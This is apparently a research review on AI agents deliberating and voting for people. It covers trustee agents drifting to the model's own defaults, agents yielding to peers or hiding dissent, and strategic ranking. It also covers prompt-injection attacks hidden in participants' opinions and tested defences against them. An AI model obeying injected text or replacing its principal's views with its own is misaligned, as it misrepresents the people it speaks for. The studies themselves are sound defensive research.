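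*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the votes of delegate and trustee agents. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 invented Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) then voted on fifteen policies on each person's behalf. Ten were contested, such as raising the minimum wage. Experts largely agree on the other five, which included compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren and limits on carbon emissions.

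As a delegate, the model read a biography and predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, if the policy passed and if it failed, and voted for the better outcome. It made these estimates for several points in time, so it also needed a rule for weighing the present against the future. Fulay and colleagues tried two. One divides the next 30 years into six periods of five years and gives each period less weight than the one before:

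U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, the last period counts 59% as much as the first. If α is 0.5, it counts only 3% as much. The other rule uses one short-term score and one long-term score:

U(α) = α × u(short) + (1 − α) × u(long).

A high α makes the trustee patient in the six-period formula but impatient in the two-score formula, so a designer who copied a setting from one to the other would get the opposite of what they wanted.

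One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Using the two-score rule, Claude rated universal healthcare's effect on her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term if the policy passed, and at 75 and 50 if it failed. When α, the weight on the short term, is 0.8, passing is worth 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 70 = 58 and failing is worth 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70, so Claude votes no as a trustee. When α is 0.2, passing is worth 67 and failing 55, so it votes yes. The vote flips at α = 0.5. As a delegate, Claude voted no because of Maria's party and her belief in individual responsibility.

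Changing α does not always bring the trustee back into line with the delegate. Margaret, another invented Republican, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. For a state pension for everyone over 65, GPT-4o gave her scores of 85 and 90 if it passed and 50 and 40 if it failed, so her trustee votes yes whatever the value of α. Her delegate voted no because Margaret believes in self-reliance. The reasoning behind the trustee's scores covers her money and health but not that belief. The two agents differ in what they consider as well as how far ahead they look. Ines's objection to ministers deciding about family life could be left out in the same way, because it is a matter of principle and doesn't make her better or worse off.

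The models produced the scores themselves. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own position on every policy, without describing any voter, and called this its default. On contested policies, Claude Sonnet's delegates voted in line with its default 57% of the time, compared with 72% for its trustees when they were set to favour the long term. Agreement rose from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. The defaults were mostly liberal. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% among delegates to 92% among these trustees.

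The shift was very uneven. The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model's default.

| Invented voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

A platform that gave everyone a trustee would, on these figures, leave most Democrats' votes alone and reverse a large share of Republicans' votes.

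The case for trustees rests on policies that experts agree about. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% among delegates to almost 100% among trustees, and Republicans' agreement with experts across all five policies rose from 68% to 87%. But the models' defaults nearly always matched expert opinion on these policies, so the votes would have moved the same way whether the models weighed the evidence or followed their defaults. To tell which happened, researchers would need to test policies on which a model's default is wrong.

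Some of the shift in the smaller models came from a tendency to approve policies without judging them. Fulay and colleagues also put each policy in an opposite wording, and GPT-4o-mini's trustees often approved both. They backed a state pension for everyone in every vote, and in 81% of votes they also backed leaving pensions to individuals. GPT-4o's trustees were far more consistent on immigration, supporting an increase in 98% of votes and a reduction in 7%. Anyone who builds a trustee should run this check, which takes almost no effort. Better models may not remove the drift towards the default, though, since it was larger in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet than in their smaller versions.

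The voters were invented, so nobody could ask Margaret whether she would have been grateful for the pension or furious about the vote. Anthis and colleagues gave their agents an instruction that falls between the two roles. The agent speaks for the person's views and must never attribute to them a view they did not express. If the discussion disproves a reason the person gave, the agent may change what it argues for, but it cannot accept a proposal on the person's behalf. Tying the agent's judgement to the person's own reasons seems a better starting point for contested issues than a score for well-being. A trustee's estimate could still be useful as private advice. For example, Ines's agent could tell her that a ban might help her son more than she assumes, and leave her vote as it is until she replies.

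### How an agent gains influence over the group

An agent's instructions also affect how much it gets of what it argues for. Anthis and colleagues first looked for this effect in open-ended discussions. They created 368 fictional Americans, had an agent interview each one, and put the agents into groups of five to write rules for governing AI swarms (large teams of AI agents that work together). The Policy Writer could end a discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth, but it ended all 1,000 after the fifth because the agents already agreed.

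The invented people were content with the results. When asked afterwards, they found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it 69% of the time in the policy of a group that had not included them. Agreement was easy in this task because a policy could contain up to ten rules, so each of the five agents could have two without anyone giving anything up. Some version of the same rule, that humans must approve certain actions, also appeared in 916 of the 1,000 policies. Quick agreement on a text like this gives little evidence of whether the people behind the agents would clash over money or enforcement.

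The team therefore switched to a task in which one agent's gain is another's loss. Each group divided a budget between four priorities. On privacy, for example, these were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for theirs. The researchers measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one each person had wanted beforehand:

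similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets).

Suppose Ines wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, and subtracting it from 100 gives a similarity of 80. Each point is one per cent of the budget, so it would be worth about €300,000 of the roughly €30 million that Madrid's residents could allocate.

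In the main experiment of 5,947 deliberations, the researchers randomly set each agent's message length, cooperativeness and analytical style, whether it asked for specific percentages, when it spoke, and which of five companies' models it ran on. All of these except analytical style had a significant effect. The effect sizes below come from a parallel run of 6,000 deliberations in which all the representatives used Google's Gemini models. For message length and cooperativeness, the figures are the measured slopes (0.36 points per ten words and 0.34 points per step) multiplied by the range tested.

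| Difference between two agents | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Writes 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Cooperativeness of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | 3.1 points |
| Asks for the person's own percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 points |
| Asks for exaggerated percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 points |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Runs on the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |
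| Argues analytically instead of with simple, emotional appeals | None detected |

How someone sets up their agent could matter more than whether they have one. The final budget scored 75.0 points for similarity to what a group's own members wanted and 68.8 for similarity to what outsiders wanted, so having an agent gained a person 6.2 points. If the effects in the table add together, a long-winded, stubborn agent that names its figures and speaks last would beat a brief, friendly one that speaks first and names none by nearly 11 points.

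Supplying percentages and speaking last probably help because of how the Policy Writer works. It has to produce percentages, so an agent that supplies some makes its task easier, and it writes each draft straight after the last agent has spoken. The result for exaggeration is mildly reassuring, because honest figures worked better than inflated ones in the main experiment and about equally well in the Gemini run. However, the researchers assigned the tactics at random and did not test a group in which people have heard that stubbornness works and instruct their agents accordingly. In such a group, the advantage might cancel out among those who know the tactic and leave those who don't worst off.

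Other work on speaking order gives no general rule, so designers will have to measure its effect in their own format. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) reports that when agents planned a group trip, later speakers had more of their proposals accepted, but only if the travellers' preferences conflicted. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted, so part of the advantage of going later is knowing more. By contrast, *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a bias towards the first speaker in debates where agents take turns. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debated in all six possible orders. Attitudes in the early rounds leaned towards whichever partisan had spoken first, but the effect had gone by the closing remarks.

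Several remedies are possible, but researchers have barely tested them. A word limit should remove most of the advantage of long messages, though it would also disadvantage people who have more to explain. In a later experiment with 746 people, Anthis and colleagues kept most agent messages to 5 to 15 words, but they did not compare this with having no limit. They also propose speaking budgets, which would let an agent speak up to a set number of times, such as ten, whenever it chose, but they say this is untested.

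Rotating the order would spread the advantage of speaking last over several rounds, but one agent would still speak last before the final draft. *AI Tour Meeting* rotated the speakers only to measure this effect. It might work better to have all agents write at the same time, without seeing one another's messages from that round, and to shuffle the messages before the Policy Writer reads them. A platform could also ask every person for their preferred percentages and pass them all on, so that nobody gains from being the only one to name a figure.

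The Gemini run partly tests what happens when everyone uses similar models. The gap between models narrowed but did not close, and the effects of length, cooperativeness, numbers and order all remained. Giving everyone the same model would remove the gap by definition, but it would also take away the choice of algorithm that Hidalgo wanted citizens to have, and any bias in that model would affect every agent.

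Cooperativeness is the hardest to equalise. A platform could set the same level for everybody, but a stubborn agent may accurately represent someone who cares a great deal. Anthis and colleagues accept that strong and detailed views can justify assertive behaviour. A fairer arrangement might let people be stubborn on a limited number of points, so that Ines could hold out for parental consent if she gave way on something else.

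### Yielding to the other agents or to the model

An agent can also stop representing its person's position even when nobody is trying to gain an advantage. It may give in to the other agents, or all of them may drift to the answer their shared model would have given anyway. Both end in agreement, so readers may not be able to tell from the transcript alone which happened.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used AI agents to replay the discussions of 100 human groups. The groups had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each person's initial answer to an agent and had the agents discuss the puzzle again. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of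 the agent groups when the model answered directly and 96% when it reasoned at length first. The agents' final answers matched their initial ones only 35% of the time in the direct mode and 17% in the reasoning mode.

Shao then stopped the agents from seeing each other's messages. Full agreement fell from 87% to 31% in the direct mode, so those agents had mostly been following each other. In the reasoning mode, agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, which means most of those agents would have reached the same answer alone. But when Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer.

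Unlike a political question, a puzzle has a correct solution, so people who start with the wrong answer ought to change their minds. Shao reports that agents agreed too little rather than too much on a subjective task. Designers should rerun a discussion with the agents' messages hidden before they credit it with producing agreement.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single representative resists pressure from other agents. The representative answered factual and reasoning questions after reading the opinions of five other agents, some of which were told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two opponents, but their accuracy collapsed when three of the five argued for the wrong answer. More capable opponents reduced accuracy more, as did longer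 arguments. When a lone opponent wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, accuracy fell by about 10 points in one of the tests. This fits the advantage that Anthis and colleagues found for long messages. The models were mostly from the GPT-4o generation, although a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

Agreement among five agents is some evidence on a factual question, but it is no evidence of what Ines wants, because those agents represent other people. If her agent gives way to them, it reports her as agreeing with something she has never seen. People give way too, but *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that agents' revised answers follow their peers' answers more closely than people's do.

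Agents that give in to a majority may also do so only outwardly. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had switched to a unanimous majority's answer. In many cases they could still detect the premise behind an agent's original answer, even after they had hidden that answer from the agent. They conclude that stated consensus can overstate agreement. A platform can't easily inspect its models this way, but it could have each agent rank the options privately after the discussion and look for rankings that contradict what the agent said in public.

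Agents can also stray from their instructions during long discussions. Research reviewed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that this can happen within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions have less influence as the transcript grows. The obvious remedy is to repeat them. Jang and colleagues tried a one-line reminder, which kept agents to their positions as firmly as having them argue those positions in an opening speech. The effect depended on the agent seeing its own earlier messages. When the researchers removed those messages, agents switched sides again, but removing an ally's messages did not have the same effect.

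Shao's agents agreed just as readily when reminded of their original belief at every turn. Repetition probably failed here because a model can try to solve a puzzle for itself, whereas it has no solution to find when the question is whether parents or the state should decide. That difference would suit Ines, who would probably want her agent to drop a factual mistake and keep her values, as long as it told her about the mistake.

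### Hidden instructions in participants' text

Stubbornness and long messages still influence the outcome through the discussion. A participant can also attack the model directly by hiding instructions to it inside a supposed opinion, which security researchers call prompt injection. This is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the opinions it is meant to process as text.

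Gudiño-Rosero and three co-authors tested such attacks on opinions that British participants had written for the Habermas Machine. For 62 yes-or-no policy questions, they replaced one person's opinion in each group with a hostile text and had seven fairly small models write the group's statement. They counted a statement as misaligned if the attack changed its stance (agreement, disagreement or neither). To avoid blaming attacks for ordinary mistakes, they used only cases in which the model had matched the majority view without an attack.

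Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable to attack. Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79% of ambiguous statements into support for it, compared with 58% of statements that had opposed it. Attacks against a policy were weaker but followed the same pattern. Texts that gave the model orders did more harm than emotional appeals or invented statistics, so the main weakness is less that the model is easy to persuade than that it fails to separate opinions from instructions. With nearly every model, attacks succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

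The researchers then added defences one at a time to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defences in place | Misaligned statements |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| The system also reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The writing model has also learned to count the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught over 99% of the hostile texts and deleted no genuine opinions, but misalignment fell by only ten points. Most of the remaining misalignment probably came from the small model's inability to work out what the majority thought, which would explain why training it to count helped much more. Giving an untrained model a calculator also helped, leaving 29.6% of statements misaligned.

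These defences changed about 15% of results even when nobody was attacking. The detector may also miss new kinds of attack, particularly if attackers can practise on it. Reducing opinions to a stance and some reasons protects the model by discarding the person's wording, but it could also lose a reservation like Ines's. Because this step removes length and tone, it might cancel the advantage of long or aggressive messages, but the researchers did not test that.

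The model is also trained on the rule that a good statement takes the majority's side. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, and this defence could remove that extra weight as if it were an error. A platform whose statements are meant to bridge a divide would have to train its model on a different rule.

In all of these tests, one central model wrote the statement. On Habermolt, every agent can read every opinion, so a single hostile text could reach all of them. If they all run on the same model, it might sway them all in the same direction. A mixture of models would make that less likely, but would bring back the differences in influence that a common model removes. Habermolt has one protection that the British test lacked, because it counts the agents' rankings with a fixed formula instead of a language model. However, the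 formula would still count rankings that an attack had distorted, and voting rules are also vulnerable to dishonest rankings and duplicate agents.

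## What voting theory says about combining agents' rankings

Theorists have studied dishonest voting and duplicate candidates for decades, but mostly in elections where the list of candidates is fixed before anyone votes. On Habermolt, the voters also write the options and can add another at any time, which takes an agent a few seconds. Weaknesses that rarely matter in an election can therefore come up often.

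### Nine ballots and the Schulze method

Suppose nine agents have ranked four candidate statements about social media for under-15s. Statement A would ban it outright, B would ban it unless a parent consents, C would make companies check ages, and D would leave the law unchanged and have schools teach online safety. Ines has corrected her agent, which is now one of the three that rank B first.

| Agents | Ranking, best first |
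|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 2 | C, A, B, D |

The Schulze method first counts, for every pair of statements, how many agents prefer each one to the other. Six agents rank A above B (the four in the first row and the two in the third), and three rank B above A.

| Agents who prefer | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 3 | – | 7 | 9 |
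| C | 5 | 2 | – | 9 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | – |

Statement A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Theorists call this a cycle. Each agent's ranking is consistent, but whichever statement wins, a majority would have preferred a different one.

To break the cycle, the method also counts indirect victories. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, defines a path as a chain of statements leading from one to another, and its strength as that of its weakest link. A gets only 4 votes against C directly, but A beats B with 6 votes and B beats C with 7, so the path from A through B to C has a strength of 6. The strongest path from C to A is the direct one, with a strength of 5, so A ranks ahead of C.

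A is also ahead of B, because it has 6 votes directly and B's best path to A, through C, has a strength of 5. A leads D by 6 to 3, so it is ahead of every rival and wins. In effect, the method disregards the narrowest majority in the cycle, C's win over A.

Schulze proves that these path comparisons can't form a cycle, so at least one statement is always unbeaten, although two can tie. The number of steps needed to find the winner grows with the cube of the number of statements. A pool of 100 needs about a million steps, which a computer finishes in well under a second, so a platform can recompute the winner after every edit.

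### The same ballots under Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model treats the ballots as noisy measurements of how good each statement is. It gives each statement i a score rᵢ and assumes that the chance of an agent preferring i to j is

P(i over j) = e^rᵢ / (e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ).

AI companies use this model to train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. Low and colleagues tried it on Habermolt's rankings. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed preferences most probable. With D's score set at 0, the best fit for the nine ballots gives B a score of 2.36 and A and C 1.96 each, so B wins instead of A.

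The model ranks options by their average win rate, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, so we can find the order by counting wins. Here B wins 19 of its 27 comparisons, A and C win 16 each, and D wins 3. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century rule that gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot, produces the same order.

The model can't reproduce the cycle. Its fitted scores imply a 60% chance that an agent prefers B to A, but six of the nine agents prefer A. This is because a single score per option always implies a consistent order, as the 2026 review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* points out. Four statements produce six pairwise results, and the model has only three free numbers to describe them.

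B may still be the better choice, because three agents rank A last and none ranks B lower than third. Someone looking for a statement that most people can accept might well choose B, but the Schulze method isn't designed to find such a statement.

B leads only because D is included. Without D, A and B would tie on 10 wins each, but all nine agents prefer B to D, while only six prefer A to D. The choice between two statements that people want therefore depends on one that nobody wants, which is a serious weakness on a platform where anyone's agent can add statements. The Schulze method picks A with or without D. Schulze shows that, in general, the method's result doesn't depend on whether statements like D, which lose to every member of the leading group, are included.

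### Near-copies of a statement

Often there is no cycle, and one statement beats each of the others head to head. The Schulze method always picks that statement. Bradley–Terry may pick a different one, and an agent can cause this by accident.

Suppose three of five agents prefer the outright ban A to the consent version B, and the other two prefer B. A wins by 3 to 2. Then someone adds B′, which is B with "permission" in place of "consent", and all five agents rank it directly below B. B gains five wins over B′, which brings it to 7 wins out of 10, while A has 6, so Bradley–Terry switches the winner to B. The Schulze method still picks A, because A beats both B and B′ by 3 to 2.

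Agents tend to write such copies because Habermolt shows them all the same opinions and asks for common ground. Low and colleagues identified a "collapse" in the pool of statements. In a simulation, telling each agent to start from its own person's main concern made the pool two to three times as diverse.

Two options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes the result, except that the remaining clone may win instead. Few rules pass this test. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) lists the Schulze method among the very few that are also monotone, meaning that moving a winning statement up someone's ranking can never make it lose. When Ines revises her ranking, she can therefore move the consent version to the top without hurting its chances.

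The protection is complete only for perfect clones. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how close two options come to being clones by the share of voters who don't rank them side by side. With four or more options, removing a near-copy can change the Schulze winner, however small that share is.

It can happen with the nine ballots. Suppose an agent adds C′, a version of C with heavy fines for companies. Seven agents rank it directly below C, but two of the four that favour an outright ban put C′ first because they like the fines. C′ then beats A by 7 to 2. B gains a path of strength 7 to A, through C and C′, while A's strongest path to B still has a strength of 6. The winner changes from A to B, although no agent has changed how it ranks A and B.

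Real ballots are less troublesome. Delemazure examined votes from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small deliberating juries. The closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the outcome, especially under rules that resist perfect clones. The Schulze method therefore protects well against copies, though people may have to take that on trust. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that the method lacks a stricter property, under which voters can easily see that copies have no effect. It lacks this property because it has no natural rounds for voters to follow.

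A platform could also merge near-identical statements before the agents rank them, but someone would have to decide whether "with fines" is a trivial difference. Procaccia and colleagues propose a fix for Bradley–Terry that gives less weight to options that resemble others, and it depends on the same judgement.

### Statements that arrive late

When a new statement arrives after agents have submitted their rankings, Habermolt puts it at the median position in each ranking until the agents next run. An example with three ballots shows what can go wrong when a statement, N, is added this way.

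| Old ranking | N placed second | N placed third |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, N, B, C | A, B, N, C |
| B, C, A | B, N, C, A | B, C, N, A |
| C, A, B | C, N, A, B | C, A, N, B |

A literal reading of Habermolt's rule puts N second, because the median of three ranks is 2. N then beats A, B and C by 2 to 1 each and becomes the consensus statement, although no agent has assessed it. If N were placed third instead, it would lose to all three by 2 to 1.

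With an even number of old statements, N can sit in the middle, where it wins exactly half of its comparisons and so can't beat every rival. With an odd number, the platform has to round. If it places N in the higher position, N wins more than half of them, which can be enough to beat every rival. A platform that uses median insertion should therefore always round towards the bottom of the ranking. Even then, an unread statement can occasionally win through a cycle.

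A successful compromise also tends to be in the middle of most people's rankings. So in a divided group, the rule gives an unread text the same rankings as one that people on both sides have read and found tolerable.

The insertion isn't strictly necessary either. Low and colleagues write that the Schulze method needs complete rankings, but the method lets voters leave options unranked and counts those as tied for last. A new statement would then start at the bottom of every ballot and could not win until agents had read and ranked it. This is unfair to late statements, but only until the agents next run.

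Another option, which seems fairer, is to count only the agents that have ranked both statements in a pair. The platform would then have to set a minimum number of rankings before a statement could win. Otherwise, a statement ranked by only two agents would beat every other statement 2 to 0 if both ranked it first.

None of these fixes makes a result final. In *New Candidates Welcome!*, Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues (2011) studied votes in which options arrive after people have voted, such as a new time slot for a meeting. Under all common rules, a new option could still win because every voter might rank it first, so an old option is rarely certain to win. For some rules, including the Borda count, a computer can still quickly work out which old options can no longer win.

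On Habermolt, the person who opened a deliberation could add a statement, see it take the lead on inserted rankings, and close the deliberation before any agent has read it. To prevent this, a platform should stop accepting statements, then have every agent rank the final list before it declares a winner. Until then, it could label the leader provisional and show how many rankings came from agents rather than being inserted. The drawback is that anyone who thinks of a good statement after the deadline has to wait for a new deliberation.

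### One statement or a proportional slate

The Schulze method and Bradley–Terry both end with a single text. Suppose 100 people discuss the ban, and 60 prefer any version of it to no ban while 40 prefer no ban to any version. A rule that follows head-to-head majorities will choose some version of the ban. If 35 of the 60 prefer the outright ban and 25 prefer the consent version, the 40 can still decide between the two by backing the consent version, which then wins 65 to 35. But people who read only the winning statement won't learn that 40% of the group wanted no ban.

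In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead produce a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. With n people and k statements, each statement represents n/k people, so five statements for 100 people represent 20 each. Their method guarantees balanced justified representation, which means that no group of n/k or more people all rate their assigned statements below some level while all rating the same other statement at or above that level.

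In the 60/40 example, suppose everyone rates every statement on their own side highly and every statement on the other side poorly. If only one of the five statements opposed a ban, it would represent 20 of the 40 opponents. The other 20 would be assigned a statement in favour, and they would be just numerous enough to complain. The slate therefore needs at least two statements against a ban and, by the same reasoning, at least three in favour.

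With a slate of two, however, the guarantee covers only groups of at least 50 people. The 40 opponents are too few, so both statements could support a ban. A longer slate extends the guarantee to smaller minorities. To protect every group that makes up 10% of the participants, a slate needs ten statements, and people have to be willing to read them.

Fish and colleagues use an LLM to predict how a person would rate a statement and to write statements that a group of a given size would rate highly. To choose a slate of five statements for 100 people, the procedure first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it and removes them from the pool. It then repeats the process, starting with the remaining 80 people, until it has five statements. For much larger groups, the LLM can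 work from random samples, provided people's opinions follow some pattern.

In a pilot, 100 Americans wrote about abortion, and the procedure produced three statements for abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but accepted legal abortion in cases of hardship. A second sample of 100 people rated the statements, and 84 said the one assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The researchers assigned the statements after seeing the ratings, which somewhat inflates that figure. When they simply asked GPT-4o for a representative slate, the slate scored 78 by the same method, six fewer than the full procedure.

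In March 2025, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* described this as the only method with proven guarantees of representation. The proof assumes that the LLM does both jobs perfectly, but in the pilot its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a 0-to-6 scale.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended the guarantee to imperfect models. If predictions are never wrong by more than β points and the model writes perfectly, the shortfall a group can complain about is at most 2β points, and no procedure can guarantee a lower limit. If the model writes statements that win only 80% of the best achievable support, a group has to be 25% larger before the guarantee covers it. But β is the largest prediction error, which could be much higher than the average of 0.93 points.

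Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length give a misleading picture. Their version gives the majority 90% of the words. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, taken from Pol.is. GPT-4o gave its slates higher average ratings than those from any of four simpler methods. For Bowling Green, the average was 3.54 out of 6, compared with 3.06 for the best alternative. People might judge the slates differently.

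Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that would suit a platform like Habermolt. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and they would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough group of participants grounds for complaint. Habermolt's agents already write and rank statements, so the main change would be to collect ratings as well.

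A slate doesn't tell a council what to do, and it lets a group avoid looking for a compromise. If the council has to make a decision, the platform could publish the winning statement alongside a slate, so that the council can see how much disagreement the winning statement leaves out.

### Rankings that misstate a person's preferences

Everything so far assumes that agents rank honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if three or more options can win, and the rule doesn't use chance or let one voter decide the outcome alone, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

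The nine ballots contain such situations under both rules. Under the Schulze method, A wins, which is the worst result for Ines and the two others whose agents rank B, C, D, A. If all three agents falsely rank C above B, then C, their second choice, gets five of the nine first places and wins instead.

B wins under Bradley–Terry if every agent ranks honestly, so the four agents whose true ranking is A, B, C, D have a reason to lie. If they submit A, D, B, C instead, B's pairwise wins fall from 19 to 15, A's stay at 16, and A becomes the overall winner.

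In an ordinary election, few voters know enough about everyone else's ballots to plan this, or would bother to do the calculations. An agent can do them in seconds. Habermolt makes this easier by showing how the rankings are distributed and recomputing the winner after each edit, so a user could try different rankings until the result changed. The platform instructs its own agents to rank by their person's values. But people can also connect agents they run themselves, with any model and any instructions, and an agent told to get Ines the best possible result has a strong incentive to rank strategically.

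A single false ranking rarely changes the result in a group of hundreds. False rankings are more likely to change the result in small groups, or when many people use the same strategic agent. If everyone's agent ranks strategically, a council that reads the rankings will learn very little about what people want.

Hiding the rankings until the deadline would make strategic voting harder, but people would no longer see how their corrections affect the result. Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice removes any reason to lie, but it can select a statement that only one person supports.

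When a question comes down to a number, taking the median works better than ranking options. Suppose five people want a ban to end at ages 13, 13, 14, 15 and 16. The median is 14, and the person who wants 16 gains nothing by asking for 18. If the platform used the average instead, that exaggeration would raise the result from 14.2 to 14.6. The median resists exaggeration as long as each person prefers results closer to their own number, so a platform could use it to settle ages, budgets and deadlines, and use a ranking only for the wording.

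### One person with several agents

Independence of clones protects a group from copied statements but not from copied voters. If Ines registered two more agents with the same ranking as her first, the Schulze winner among the nine ballots would change from A to B, and registering them would take far less effort than persuading two people.

The available defences all have a price.

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs |
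|---|---|---|
| Email or phone check | Casual duplicates | Little, but addresses and numbers are easy to buy |
| Codes sent to everyone on a members' or residents' list | Most duplicates in a defined group | Works only where a good list exists, and people can hand over their codes |
| Official identity documents | Nearly all duplicates | Shuts out people without papers and can tie political views to a legal name |
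| A fee or deposit | Mass registration | Deters poorer people more than well-funded manipulators |
| Less weight for agents with near-identical rankings | Crude copies | Penalises people who really do agree |

A tenants' committee can easily check for fake or duplicate accounts against a list of flats. The choice is harder for an open national platform, where requiring identity documents is probably justified only when the result has consequences. A separate body could check the documents and pass on only a confirmation that the person is real and has no other account. Giving less weight to similar agents is the worst of these options for AI-delegated deliberation, because agents on the same model may produce similar rankings even when the people they represent have different views.

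Owners can also gain by submitting several versions of one statement. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, studied a similar problem on Arena, a website that uses Bradley–Terry to rank AI models from users' votes. Each copy of a model receives its own random set of votes, so a company that enters several copies has more chances to rank high by luck. Agents' rankings are also partly random, since the same model can rank the same statements differently on another run.

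Their remedy is to make owners rank their own entries. Where the votes contradict an owner's order, all the entries involved get the lowest of their scores, which cancels the benefit of a lucky copy. The limit on what an owner can still gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes halve it. A deliberation platform could ask authors to rank their own statements, but it would have to know which statements came from the same person, which again requires an identity check.

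Identity checks also don't stop real people from coordinating. A campaign group could publish instructions for a thousand verified supporters to paste into their agents. Each supporter is entitled to a vote, and members of parties and unions have long voted together. The platform can still ask each supporter, before the count, whether they would have chosen the ranking their agent filed.

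## Comparisons of ways to write and choose the group's statement

Even when every ranking is honest, a voting rule can only pick from the statements that someone has written, so if all of them are vague, the winner will be vague too. Low and Duys call their own process "akin to a popularity contest", because it favours bland statements that nobody objects to but may be of little use. To see whether another process would do better, Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine alternatives.

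### Ten methods on ten deliberations

All ten methods used the same agents' opinions and memories in ten of the platform's deliberations. They form four families, which differ in who writes the statements and who chooses among them.

- **One model writes, and nobody chooses.** A model reads all the opinions and produces a single statement. For the baseline, the researchers asked for a position the majority would actively endorse. A "be specific" version asked for the most concrete position the majority supports, including who does what by when. A "strongest position" version asked for one that a large minority or slim majority holds passionately.
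- **Agents write and agents choose.** These two methods use Habermolt's real records, in which agents wrote and ranked statements over several weeks. One picks the winner with the Schulze method, as the live platform does, and the other applies Bradley–Terry to the same rankings.
- **A central model writes, and agents choose.** The model writes 15 statements, aiming either for distinct policies or for strong positions. The agents rank them, and Bradley–Terry picks the winner.
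- **Agents write from their own person's main concern, and the way of choosing varies.** The winner is the Bradley–Terry favourite, or whichever of its top three an LLM judge thinks most people would endorse, or the statement a judge finds easiest to disagree with.

To score representativeness, an LLM judge read each agent's memory and opinion and chose between the method's statement and the baseline's, twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the judge changed its answer, the researchers excluded that agent. For example, if the judge contradicts itself on 10 of 50 agents and prefers the method's statement for 24 of the other 40, the method scores 24/40, or 0.60. The baseline scores 0.50 by definition. For actionability, a judge rated each statement from 1 to 5.

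The researchers found that such scores are sensitive to how the test is set up. When they used a single judge, the win rates varied widely depending on which model had written each statement. They therefore had one model, Gemini 3 Flash, write all the new statements, as it does on the live platform, and used two judges from other companies, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude had given 95% of statements a 2 on an earlier actionability scale that lacked detailed definitions.

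| Method | Representativeness (GPT) | Representativeness (Claude) | Actionability (GPT) | Actionability (Claude) |
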